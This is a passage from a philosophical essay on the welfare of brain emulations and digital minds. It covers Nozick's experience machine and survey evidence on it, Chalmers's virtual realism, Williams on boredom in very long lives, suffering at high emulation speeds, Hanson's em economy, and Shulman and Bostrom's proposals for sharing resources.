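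Evidence about speed is harder to get because living brains cover a narrow range. The flicker-fusion rates Mogensen compared, from the leatherback turtle's to those of the fastest insects, differ by a factor of about 23, and the insects may not feel anything. Engineers could build brain-like hardware and run it at many speeds to check whether its internal responses kept the same pattern. If the pattern broke down above some speed, even functionalists would have reason to doubt that the mind was still intact. If it held up to k = 1,000, only someone who thinks experience needs a particular physical rate would have a reason to treat the fast run differently from the slow one.

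## The view that embodied life is better than virtual life

Even if an upload is conscious and happy, somebody could object that it has no body and only seems to climb mountains. The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known version of this objection, though not about uploads. In *The Experience Machine*, Nozick (1974) imagines neuropsychologists who stimulate the brain of a person floating in a tank so that she seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, and while in the tank she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay outside.

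Nozick expects people to refuse, and he gives three reasons.

1. People want to do certain things, and not just have the experience of doing them.
2. They want to be a certain sort of person. Someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor kind, but an "indeterminate blob".
3. They want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

If hedonism were true, refusing to enter Nozick's experience machine would be a mistake, because the machine offers more pleasure than ordinary life. Nozick concludes that something besides experience matters. In 1989 he added a case that needs no technology. A man is happy because he believes that critics admire his art, his partner is faithful and his children love him. All of these beliefs are false, but he never finds out. Few parents would want such a life for their child, however pleasant it felt.

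### A shared world instead of a tank

Uploads in the kind of virtual world Karnofsky describes know where they are, live among other uploads and decide for themselves what to do. This removes much of Nozick's worry about doing things. An upload that writes a novel in a virtual study has really written one, which its neighbours can read, and two uploads can really become friends. The worry remains for goals that involve particular physical things, such as climbing Everest, cleaning up a river or holding a newborn grandchild. An upload can train for a hard virtual climb and reach the top, but that won't fulfil a wish to stand on Everest itself.

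Nozick's worry about character mostly doesn't apply to uploads. He thought a person on the experience machine would make no choices, so there would be no fact about what she was like. An upload can keep a promise when doing so is hard, or betray a friend, so it has as much opportunity as anyone to be loyal or cruel. Whether it can be brave is less clear if nothing in its world can hurt it.

Contact with a deeper reality is the hardest thing for a virtual world to provide, because engineers built that world, though not everything in it. Evolution and decades of embodied life produced the minds of an upload's neighbours, and mathematics is the same inside as outside. An upload can also see the same stars we do through a telescope, although one that thinks much faster than a human would find the wait for anything to move very long.

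In 1989, Nozick considered a shared machine in which everyone floats in the same tank and has coordinated illusions. He thought it would be less objectionable than a solitary machine but "objectionable nevertheless", because people want both company and actuality. The people in his tank are under an illusion, however, so his verdict doesn't directly apply to people who know that their world is virtual. Whether those people are cut off from reality depends partly on whether virtual things are real.

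### Whether virtual things are real

Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual objects are real. On his view, a virtual tree is a data structure inside a computer. It has effects, such as blocking a path, and it goes on existing when nobody is looking. A person who knows she is in a virtual world doesn't mistake the tree for a wooden one, so she is under no illusion. Chalmers thinks something that exists, has effects and doesn't depend on anyone's mind is real in most of the senses people care about.

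Whether a virtual thing is a genuine thing of its kind is a further question, and the answer depends on the kind. A virtual kitten is not a kitten, but a simulated calculator really does add, as in the reply to Searle. Conversations and friendships seem more like the calculator, which suggests that virtual ones can be genuine.

In *The Virtual Society*, a master's thesis that builds on Chalmers's book, Rodley (2025) explains how Chalmers moves from the claim that virtual objects are real to the claim that virtual lives can be good. Chalmers starts from an objective-list theory and argues that the goods on the list are available in a virtual world as convincing as the physical one. He calls the technology a reality machine, to distinguish it from Nozick's experience machine. Its users know they are in it, can meet their friends there and can leave when they like. Nothing in it is scripted,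 so users can be "genuinely courageous or genuinely kind".

A human visitor to a reality machine can take off the headset and go home, but an upload whose brain was destroyed in the scan has no body to return to and can at most borrow a robot's. Such an upload would face the permanence that helped make Nozick's experience machine frightening.

Neil McDonnell and Nathan Wildman reject Chalmers's account of virtual objects. In *Virtual Reality: Digital or Fictional?* (2019), they argue that virtual objects are better understood as parts of a fiction. A cardboard dragon on a stage is a real piece of cardboard, but the dragon exists only in the play. In the same way, when a player kills a virtual dragon, the computer changes real data, but the killing happens only in the fiction. If they are right, an upload that spent a century slaying dragons would have spent it playing a game. Its novels and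 friendships would still be real, because they don't depend on make-believe.

Rodley notices that Chalmers's answer to Nozick depends on how this dispute is settled. Chalmers says that people can really do things in virtual worlds because those worlds are not illusions, so his answer fails if they are. Rodley therefore grants, for the sake of argument, that simulated worlds aren't real and defends life in them anyway, arguing that a person who knows she lives in one is not being deceived.

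Someone could also accept that a virtual tree is a real data structure and still not want it. They may love forests because forests grew without anybody's plan. According to Rodley, Chalmers replies that many of us already live in cities, which people built. Rodley doubts that this is enough, because a city still has sky, wind and rivers, and belongs to the same physical system as everything around it. Cities show that people can live well with very little wilderness, but give less reason to think that they would live well with none.

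Virtual communities also depend on machines. Rodley points out that the residents of a town can still talk and trade during a blackout, while the members of a virtual community lose access to it. A power cut would stop uploads themselves, along with their virtual world. They would notice nothing until the power came back and they saw that the outside date had jumped, and they would be dead if their stored data were lost. So uploads would have a practical reason to stay in touch with physical reality, even if they saw no deeper value in it.

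### Why people refuse the machine

Nozick's argument infers what is good for people from what they choose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this can't be a strict deduction, since most people might value something that has no value. The argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, which is that people refuse the machine because contact with reality is good for them. The inference is weak if something else explains the refusals.

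Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, gave Nozick's original story to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. But about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story rules out, for example that the machine might break down. Philosophers refuse at a similar rate. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*), 77 per cent of 1,642 philosophers would stay out and 13 per cent would enter. They don't seem to think about the case much more carefully than other people. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the story, compared with 39 per cent of laypeople.

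Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked 72 American students to imagine that they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine, and whether they wanted to unplug. Each of three versions went to 24 students. When their real life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent said they would stay in the machine. When they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half still said they would stay. If people cared mainly about reality, nearly everyone should have chosen Monaco. De Brigard attributes the result to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. He still defends this explanation in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025).

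These results are weaker than they look. With only 24 students, a result of half is compatible with anything from about 31 to 69 per cent of similar students. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the 13 per cent who chose reality without mentioning that they were choosing prison. A better objection, raised by Basil Smith in 2011, is that a student who unplugs loses everyone she has ever known, so staying for their sake is hardly irrational.

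Weijers tried to remove the bias in both directions. About 80 students read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his best experiences happened in the machine. Boris must now settle permanently in one or the other, and the students had to say which was best for him. About 55 per cent chose the machine. Weijers also tested versions in between, and no single change to the story accounted for the whole result. The machine became more popular when it was described more fully, when people chose for a stranger instead of themselves, and when the stranger's past was split equally between the machine and reality.

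Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, replies that Boris's choice still involves pleasure as well as reality, because the machine would make him far happier. The students might have thought that reality is good for Boris but that so much extra pleasure is better. De Brigard's figures fit this explanation, since far more people left the machine for a pleasant reality than for an unpleasant one. Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 of the 81 people who read it online chose reality.

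Rowland did not let participants answer "it makes no difference", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious mistake. A person who is 99 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality if she gives up nothing by doing so, in case she is wrong. Rowland can partly answer this, because participants also explained their choices in writing, and only one of the 73 said that the two lives were equally good. So the experiment is decent evidence that most people think reality is worth something. It can't show how much, because nobody had to give up anything for it.

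*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) suggests that much of the reluctance is about other people. Weijers asked 140 Americans online whether it would be best for them to accept a permanent place in a machine built for one, and 42 per cent said yes. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and that they would never be in contact again. Of these 101, 68 per cent would accept. Weijers concludes that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The change is large, but the percentages don't quite support his conclusion, because they measure how many people would refuse and not how much each person values reality.

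The machines in these experiments deceive and isolate people, while uploads could keep real company and know the truth about their surroundings. If people refuse the machines in large part because of their relationships, a virtual world that their friends have already joined should be far more attractive than Nozick's tank. But Rowland's result suggests that many people would still feel that something was missing.

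### A body for the brain model

Another argument holds that a person needs a body to feel much or to have a sense of self. William James proposed in 1884 that people feel afraid because they notice themselves trembling, rather than trembling because they are afraid. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio has developed a related view, as has Seth, who traces emotion to the brain's regulation of the body. Both think that emotion and the background sense of being a self depend on signals from the heart, gut and blood. On this view, a model of a brain alone would receive none of these signals, so its emotions would be distorted or absent.

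Experiments on body ownership support the claim about the self. In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen reported in 1998, an experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and many people start to feel that the rubber hand is their own. Keisuke Suzuki, Seth and colleagues (2013) showed people a virtual hand that changed colour, and people felt more strongly that it was theirs when the changes were in time with their heartbeat than when they were not. So the brain uses signals from inside the body to identify its own body. It also accepts a virtual hand fairly readily, which is encouraging for uploads.

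The evidence about emotion is more mixed. In 1966 George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries, which block many signals from the body. They reported less intense anger and fear than before their injuries, especially the men injured higher up the spine. But Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) found that people with such injuries still had strong emotions, some stronger than before. Neither study shows what would happen to a brain with no bodily signals, because some nerves bypass the spinal cord and hormones still reach the brain through the blood.

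At most, the argument shows that an emulation needs a modelled body, which doesn't have to be made of flesh. If the body simulator also modelled a heart, a gut and a hormone system, the brain model would receive the signals it needs. Seth would still object that none of this is alive. For anyone not persuaded by his argument about living matter, the problem is one of engineering. It could be an unpleasant problem, because the first simulated bodies would be crude and nobody knows how a slightly wrong heartbeat would affect a person's mood over eighty years.

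### Life without hunger, fatigue or risk

Once the body is software, its owner can ask for changes. Karnofsky's Alice, who eats only for pleasure, might enjoy food less than she expected if engineers deleted hunger and left the rest of the brain model alone. In experiments that Michel Cabanac described in 1971, fasting people enjoyed a sip of sugar water but found the same sip unpleasant after they had swallowed a lot of it. Engineers might do better to keep ordinary appetite and remove only starvation, unless they could also redesign the pleasure of eating.

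Fatigue is harder to remove because much of it comes from the brain. Sleep seems to help the brain store memories, for example, and a faithful emulation would inherit the original's need for sleep. An upload that no longer felt tired but still needed sleep might feel fine while becoming increasingly confused.

Removing risk raises the doubt about courage again, because climbing takes no bravery if a virtual climber can't be hurt. Achievements might also mean less in a world where anyone can have anything. Chalmers expects virtual worlds to make many material goods abundant, including a private island for everyone who wants one. Rodley, who defends such worlds, uses the term "too-goodism" for the worry that so much choice and so little danger would be bad for people.

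An upload would still have plenty to lose. It could ruin a friendship, or waste thirty years on a theory that turns out to be false. People also take on difficulties they could avoid, as when climbers refuse bottled oxygen. A storm might not test a climber who could switch it off, as the sole owner of a virtual world could. But a community could agree on rules that no member can change alone, and then a climber who fell might lose years of progress with no way to undo it. Many dangers of embodied life also do nothing for anyone's character. Even though some people become braver when they get cancer, hardly anyone would give it to them for that reason.

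### Boredom after three hundred years

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought a life could go on too long even if nothing went wrong with the body. His essay *The Makropulos Case* (1973) takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years. Everything has become joyless to her. She refuses to take the elixir again, and dies.

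At k = 1,000, an upload would live through 342 years in about 125 days. If it began in January, it could be as bored as Elina was by early May. Running faster wouldn't make it bored after fewer years of emulated time, but the boredom would arrive much sooner on the calendar. This is a problem even for those who agree with Mogensen that speed adds no welfare, because people tire of things as their brains change with repetition, and those changes would also happen a thousand times faster.

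Williams argues that Elina's boredom came from living so long with a settled character. His argument relies on categorical desires, his term for desires that give a person a reason to go on living. Wanting to finish a book is categorical, whereas people usually want lunch only on the assumption that they will be alive to eat it. A person with a settled character has a limited stock of categorical desires, and in an endless life everything that could happen to someone of that character will eventually have happened. She could avoid this by changing her character, but Williams says that the person who survives must still clearly be her, and that her future life must have enough to do with the aims that make her want to survive now.

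The weakest step is the claim that a settled character runs out of things to want. John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that some pleasures are repeatable. A runner needs to finish a race only once to prove that she can, but people return to music, sex and good food all their lives and don't seem to tire of them. Forgetting helps too, since a novel that an upload last read two hundred years ago would be nearly new to it. Philosophers are about evenly divided on whether to side with Elina. In a survey published by PhilPeople, 45 per cent of 1,113 philosophers would choose immortality and 41 per cent would not.

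Much would depend on whether an upload had company that ran as fast as it did. If only ordinary humans wrote books, an upload at k = 1,000 would get one year's worth of new books for every thousand years it lived. A large population of equally fast uploads could write, invent and argue at its own speed. An upload that grew tired of its life could also ask somebody to pause it for a century of wall-clock time and wake up to a changed world.

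Nozick thinks the value of a life depends on the order of its happiness as well as the total, which is all a hedonist would count. Most people would prefer a life that gets happier to one that gets less happy, even if the total is the same, and some would accept a slightly lower total to have it. If uploads do eventually lose interest in their lives, a long decline into tedium would therefore make those lives worse than their total happiness suggests. Nozick allows that a vastly greater total might change the choice, and advocates of fast uploads promise such a total.

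In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can accomplish everything that now takes human effort. He distinguishes feeling bored from having a life that is in fact uninteresting. Engineers might remove the feeling by altering the brain, but that would not make the life interesting. John Rawls once imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. An upload with its capacity for interest turned up high enough could do this for a thousand years without feeling bored.

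Purpose is a related problem, because in a solved world nobody needs anyone's work. Bostrom answers that people would still have pleasure and richly detailed experience, and could do things for their own sake. They could also give themselves or one another artificial purposes, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Some purposes would come from traditions and relationships in which one person can't replace another. For example, a woman may want a birthday letter from her oldest friend even if a machine could write a better one.

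Williams's claim that a changed character would defeat the purpose of surviving also bears on the proposal to alter an upload's capacity for interest. If engineers rewrote Elina so that she woke up fascinated by everything, she might not have got what she wanted. A gradual change that she chose at each stage seems much less troubling. Most people at forty no longer care about what absorbed them at nine, but they don't usually think that the child died. This is a good reply to Williams, but it works less well for someone with an objective-list theory, who wants the upload's interest to respond to things that deserve it. Such a person could accept edits that made music fresh again and reject ones that made grass-counting absorbing.

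### Bodies that fail

Comparisons between embodied and virtual life tend to assume a healthy body. Nozick asks whether the experience machine would give someone the very best life, and sets aside people whose alternative is torture. Many people's lives fall between these extremes. The World Health Organization estimates that 1.3 billion people, about one in six, have a significant disability, and illness and ageing eventually limit nearly everybody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that somebody with chronic pain or depression could reasonably want to plug in. In the first of Weijers's two surveys, people who had felt more depressed in the past week were more willing to do so, but he tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, so this result is only suggestive.

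Some disabled people have already formed friendships in virtual worlds that their disabilities made difficult elsewhere. Mats Steen, a Norwegian with a muscle-wasting disease, spent thousands of hours in the online game *World of Warcraft* before he died in 2014 at 25. His parents thought he had been lonely. When they announced his death on his blog, friends across Europe whom he had comforted and advised for years sent messages, and some travelled to his funeral. De Brigard similarly cites users of the online virtual world *Second Life* who find meaning and fulfilment there.

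Not every disabled life is an argument for uploading. When Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 people with disabilities in the 1990s, about 54 per cent of those with serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Some of the hardship of disability also comes from stairs, employers and other people's attitudes, which could change without anyone leaving their body. Ageing is a stronger argument for uploading, because accessible buildings and fairer laws don't stop it from killing people.

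If subjective time counts, a virtual life can be much worse per hour than an embodied one and still be worth choosing. Suppose an hour of virtual life is worth half as much as an hour of healthy embodied life. If subjective time counts, an upload at k = 1,000 would get as much good from one calendar year as a human gets from 500. To deny that the upload is better off, a defender of embodied life has to say that virtual hours are worth less than a thousandth of embodied ones, or that no number of them can make up for what is missing. If speed adds nothing, the same upload gets only half a year's worth of good from each calendar year. A healthy woman of twenty would then do better to keep her body for as long as it lasted. A woman of ninety with a year to live would still gain from any upload that ran for more than two calendar years.

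## The worry that fast minds would suffer more or crowd out humans

If subjective time counts, speed multiplies pain as well as pleasure. Suppose an upload's life is mildly pleasant, worth +0.1 per subjective year. At a speedup of k = 1,000, each calendar year is worth +100. If dull work and simulated back pain lower the average to −0.1, each calendar year is worth −100. The same change would lower a human's welfare by only 0.2 a year. Someone who agrees with Mogensen that speed adds no welfare can dismiss this worry, but then also has to reject the claim that speed multiplies happiness.

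An upload also begins with a human capacity for pain. If Shulman and Bostrom are right that evolution made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, a terrible hour harms an unmodified upload more than a wonderful hour benefits it, and running the upload faster doesn't change that.

### An hour of distress at a thousandfold speed

A fault in the body simulator could make an upload feel as if it is suffocating. If the engineer on duty is at lunch and the fault goes unfixed for an hour, an upload running at k = 1,000 would feel this for 1,000 emulated hours, or about 42 days.

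| Wall-clock time before someone steps in | Emulated time in distress at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 17 minutes |
| 1 minute | 17 hours |
| 1 hour | 42 days |
| 8 hours (overnight) | 11 months |
| 63 hours (Friday evening to Monday morning) | 7 years |

To keep the distress below one emulated minute, somebody would have to notice the fault and stop the emulation within 0.06 seconds. People take about 0.2 seconds to press a button when a light comes on, so no human supervisor could react in time.

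Software could react in time, but its designers would have to know which activity in the brain model amounts to distress. The upload could have its own stop button, which would help if it was calm enough to press it and the upload's owner hadn't disabled the button. Nearby uploads running at the same speed would notice its distress as quickly as human neighbours notice each other's, so a fast upload running alone is in the most danger.

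Engineers could also start an untested emulation very slowly. At k = 0.001, an emulation that was suffocating throughout the engineer's lunch hour would experience only 3.6 seconds of it. But one emulated day of testing would take nearly three years, and anyone paying for the tests would want to raise the speed before the tests were finished.

### Copies, wages and deletion

Ordinary working life could also make uploads miserable. Once a firm has an emulation of a skilled worker, a second one costs only the hardware to run it. Suppose, for illustration, that an emulated accountant earns $40 an hour and her hardware costs $1. Each extra copy makes $39 an hour for whoever runs it, so people run more copies, and competition between the copies pushes the wage towards $1. Shulman and Bostrom call this level machine subsistence. It may be too low to support a human, or an older emulation that needs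 more hardware to do the same work.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a whole society of emulations, which he calls "ems", that works this way. He expects typical ems to run at about a thousand times human speed. Doubling an em's speed takes only about double the hardware. So, up to the limits of the technology, an hour of work as the em experiences it costs an employer no more at high speed, and the employer gets the results sooner.

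Cheap copying also makes workers disposable. A human replacement starts as a baby and needs years of upbringing, whereas a firm can delete an emulation and immediately run a newer edition on the same machine. Shulman and Bostrom think economic pressure could make this very frequent. Vast numbers of psychologically adult minds that could live for centuries would then expect to be deleted at the next upgrade. If dying young is a great loss, especially when others live long lives, these minds would have an unusually strong claim to the resources needed to keep them running. If death is also bad in itself, apart from the life it cuts off, rapid turnover makes things worse by causing more deaths per year of life.

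Firms could run old copies slowly in retirement instead of deleting them, but this would always cost something. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Hanson reasons that an em needs about the same amount of memory at any speed, so once memory is the main expense, slowing the em further saves little.

### Whether working copies would be glad to be alive

Hanson doesn't think that low wages would make ems miserable. Most people in history lived close to subsistence, and many of them presumably found their lives worth living. An em on subsistence wages would also avoid much of what made poverty painful. It needn't go hungry or fall ill, and its virtual home and body could be luxurious because they would cost very little to compute.

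He also expects employers to choose whom to copy, so most ems would descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people. Such people tend to be absorbed in their work and wouldn't mind spending most of their waking hours on it, and an employer who can copy anybody has little reason to copy someone who hates the job.

This is a fair reply to the idea that poor workers must be miserable. But competition selects for output, so happiness survives only if it makes workers more productive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom warns that the most efficient work might be intense, repetitive drudgery. The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, asked in a 2016 review why the owners of ems wouldn't motivate them with threats of hunger or pain. A defender of Hanson can answer that fear is a poor way to get careful or inventive work out of people. That may be true of humans, but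 employers could test whether it is true of ems. They could treat a thousand copies of one worker in a thousand different ways and keep whichever treatment produced the most, which might not be a kind one.

An em's own opinion of its life would be hard to interpret. If employers stop copying people who would rather not exist, nearly every em will say it wants to go on living. A desire theorist would take that as good evidence that the em's life is worth living, but a hedonist would give it less weight, because someone can want to go on living through years that contain more pain than pleasure.

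The sharpest disagreement is about short-lived copies. Hanson describes "spurs", copies that an em makes for a single task and that end or retire when the task is done. He suggests that ems might think of a spur's end as something like forgetting an afternoon, because the original em lives on and remembers everything up to the split. This view is easiest to accept if the spur and the original are the same person.

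The comparison is weaker for fast spurs, however. At k = 1,000, a spur that works for four wall-clock hours lives through 167 days. In that time it could make a friend or change its mind about what matters to it. Ending it would erase those months of somebody's life, and the em that sent it would remember none of them.

### Damaged emulations and the duty to look after them

Long before emulations formed an economy, engineers would probably make mistakes in building the first ones. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg, co-author of the 2008 roadmap, said that early scans might be flawed and could leave people with a duty to care for brain-damaged emulations.

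Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. Since nobody can be sure whether an emulated mouse feels anything, researchers should assume that it could have the same mental properties as a living mouse and treat it accordingly. If pinching a living mouse's tail is cruel, they should treat pinching an emulated mouse's simulated tail as cruel too. This precaution may inconvenience researchers unnecessarily, but it would prevent a great deal of pain if emulations can feel it.

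Human emulations raise a harder problem. In Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*, Sandberg says, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses." BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his argument that if it would be wrong to let a biological patient die, it would be wrong to switch off an emulation in the same condition. Researchers could then accumulate many emulated "patients" that use up resources, do nothing to improve the technology and have no realistic chance of a cure.

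A damaged emulation could be paused. While paused, it would feel nothing and need only storage, and it could resume if someone learned how to repair it. But a pause that nobody intends to end is hard to tell apart from death, and a laboratory could easily use one to hide its failures.

Sandberg also suggests safeguards. According to Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer*, he proposes that researchers give virtual mice virtual painkillers and try to ensure a high quality of life for their subjects. A virtual painkiller could be better than a real one, because software can block a pain signal without damaging the liver. For human emulations, he considers a right to run in real time, since a person run too slowly loses touch with everyone she knows. BioEdge adds questions about privacy and what legal redress an emulation would have if somebody hacked it.

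Some philosophers think nobody should take the risk. Thomas Metzinger compares building the first conscious machines to engineering infants with mental deficits for research. He says the machines would feel their own defects and would have "no representatives in any ethics committee". In 2021 he called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a forum post that summarises his argument, says that it applies to Hanson's ems and Karnofsky's digital people as well as to AI research. The comparison fits the first damaged scans well, but it fits a faithful emulation of a healthy volunteer less well because she already has life experience and could say beforehand what risks she would accept, though the emulation would bear the consequences.

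In *Sims and Vulnerability*, Chomanski (2022) treats the vulnerability of emulated minds as mainly a problem of institutional design, and concludes that many competing institutions would probably protect them better than one central authority. This makes sense if emulations can choose their hosts, because they could leave one that mistreats them for a kinder one, whereas under a central authority they would have nowhere else to go. But if employers choose the hosts, competition would favour the cheapest, just as it drove wages down to the price of hardware.

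### Sharing with minds that need less

If uploads do well, their claims on resources could still leave humans with very little. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of an energy budget that could keep one human alive for a month or run ten digital minds for a year. The digital minds would get 120 months of life from the same energy, before counting any extra speed. If scarce energy goes where it does the most good, it will go to them. Under a simple form of utilitarianism, humans should hand over everything and let humanity die out once it is no longer useful.

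Most people reject that conclusion, but Shulman and Bostrom show that more familiar principles can also leave humans badly off. Suppose a government has a million units to spend on a basic income, and a human needs 100 units to live while an emulation needs 1. With 1,000 humans and 900,000 emulations, equal payments come to about 1.1 units each, so the emulations live and the humans starve. Spending the money to sustain as much life as possible would be no better for the humans. Equal votes wouldn't protect them either, since emulations would outnumber them 900 to 1 and could rewrite property rules.

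*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post for Arb Research, replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments. Many countries pay disability benefits, and few citizens think this discriminates against everyone else. Humans could likewise receive more because they need more. In the example, paying each person according to need costs 100,000 units for the humans and 900,000 for the emulations, which uses exactly the whole budget.

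That answers the charge of unfairness, but the arrangement lasts only until somebody makes more copies. With 1.8 million emulations, the budget can't support everyone, and supporting one human costs as much as supporting 100 emulations. The dispute is then about who may reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste, we would surely regulate it. Parents might have to post a bond to cover each child's needs, or apply for one of a limited number of permits. Someone who copied herself to win an election might have to share her one vote with the copies. If such rules would be acceptable for humans with these powers, they may be acceptable for emulations.

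Favouring humans simply because they are human is harder to defend. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify oppressing other groups, and ask how this one would differ from a doctrine of racial supremacy. A mind very unlike ours might reasonably have different entitlements, but they acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't apply to emulations, which are very like us. People might instead claim a right to put their own community first, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. But an upload that still works with the same colleagues and keeps in touch with its family would belong to that community too.

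### A tiny share of an enormous economy

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise. Compare three ways of dividing the resources of a rich future:

- Humans get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get everything.
- Super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent.

A utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare would consider the compromise about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that it may be more than 90 per cent as good for humans as keeping everything, because digital minds would make the economy so much larger. If output grew a millionfold, 0.01 per cent of it would still be 100 times everything humans produce today. Someone unsure which moral theory is right could therefore accept the compromise as a hedge, and two opposing sides could accept it to avoid a fight.

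The Arb Research post objects that Shulman and Bostrom never explain their figure of 90 per cent. The figure presumably depends on extra money mattering less to people who are already rich, but the result changes greatly with how much less it matters. Suppose every tenfold increase in wealth improves a human life by the same amount. A millionfold increase would give humans six such improvements if they kept all of it. The hundredfold increase they get under the compromise would give them two, which is only a third of the possible gain. For the compromise to deliver 90 per cent, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10^40, or human welfare would have to level off much more sharply as wealth rises. The post also notes that Bostrom himself once suggested that very rich humans might find new and expensive ways to be happy. Even so, a hundredfold increase in wealth would be very good for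 humanity.

A greater difficulty is making the agreement last when one side is far more numerous and thinks far faster. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They ask whether it would be wrong to design someone's preferences, and reply that a programmer who builds a mind from scratch has to give it some preferences. That reply doesn't apply to uploads, which start with the values of the people they came from. Rewriting those values to keep uploads loyal to humans would be much closer to brainwashing. If most digital minds were uploads, the agreement would have to rest on law, mutual advantage and whatever affection they kept for the people they used to be.

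Shulman and Bostrom would also include measures in the compromise to prevent extraordinarily bad lives, even if this left humans somewhat worse off. Humans can flourish without anybody creating such lives, and nearly every moral view holds that they should be avoided.

### Agar's case for not creating them

According to Shulman and Bostrom, the philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Humanity's End* (2010) that we have a reason, at least from a human point of view, to oppose creating beings with greater moral status, more power or a greater capacity for well-being than humans. On his argument, such beings would have the dominant claim to scarce resources, and humans would be obliged to give way to them.

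Agar's argument is about what we would owe such beings. It applies even if they would behave well, so making them friendly doesn't answer it. Parents often limit the size of their families for a similar reason, without assuming that another child would behave badly.

Shulman and Bostrom say a person-affecting view could support Agar's conclusion, since creating super-beneficiaries would harm people who already exist. They object that a strict version of this view would give us no reason to cut emissions for the sake of people living two centuries from now. Cutting emissions today changes who will meet and have children, so the people alive then will be different people from those who would otherwise have existed. On the strict view, the cuts therefore benefit none of them.

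The Arb Research post criticises this argument as too hasty. Someone can think that creating happy people is morally neutral without believing that an act is good only if it benefits a particular person. They can then support cutting emissions and still see no loss in a future without super-beneficiaries. On asymmetric views, we have strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no matching reason to create happy ones. These views would favour great caution about fast minds, given how much misery a single failure could cause.

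Agar's argument is hard to apply to uploading, because a super-beneficiary need not be a new being. If a dying woman survives as an upload and later pays for more speed, her claim on resources grows, and refusing her the speed would deprive an existing person of a great deal of life. Agar's reasoning could still support limits on her claims, but anyone applying it would have to weigh her interests along with everybody else's.

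### What specialists expected in 2025

The best available evidence about expert opinion is a survey of 67 people that Caviola and Saad conducted in February and March 2025 and reported in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The respondents included digital minds researchers, AI researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to count only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

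In one item, respondents completed the sentence "The collective digital mind welfare will (in expectation) be on net" using a scale from 1 (strongly negative) through 4 (roughly neutral) to 7 (strongly positive). The item covered all digital minds existing ten years after the first. Of the 52 people who answered, 20 per cent expected a negative result. The median answer was 5 and the mean 4.4, so the typical respondent was mildly hopeful.

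Another question asked what proportion of that welfare would "come from digital minds with welfare capacity greater than 1,000 humans". Only 45 people answered. The most common answer was zero, and the median was 7.5 per cent in the main text and 10 per cent in an appendix. A minority gave high figures, which raised the mean to 23 per cent. Some respondents doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years or would have a commercial reason to, and others doubted that the comparison with humans was meaningful. On the other side, respondents mentioned that faster hardware could give a mind far more experience in the same time. The survey also records an objection, in comments on a related question, that the extra experience adds no welfare if welfare depends on objective duration.

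For both items, respondents had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, so they were not forecasting the lives of uploads. In a separate question without that assumption, the median respondent gave a brain simulation a 15 per cent chance of being the first digital mind and a machine-learning system a 50 per cent chance.

Some of their reasons still apply to uploads. Several people feared that digital minds would do monotonous work without legal protection, for owners who didn't believe they could feel, and an upload could face the same conditions. The fear that training itself might hurt is specific to machine learning. The hope that designers will build minds to enjoy their tasks is also mostly specific to machine learning, because an upload already has its own tastes.

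Under the same assumption, the respondents' median forecast was that digital minds would collectively match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. They expected that after ten years, about half of citizens would favour basic protection from harm for digital minds and 30 per cent would favour wider civil rights. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who already think digital minds are likely or important.

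## How fast an emulated brain could run

The hopes and fears about uploads both depend on speed. The thousand years of life in one calendar year and the 42 days of suffocation in an engineer's lunch hour both assume that an upload runs 1,000 times as fast as a human brain (k = 1,000). Shulman and Bostrom base such figures on comparing computer clocks with neurons. A modern processor's clock ticks about three billion times a second, three million times as often as the fastest neurons fire.

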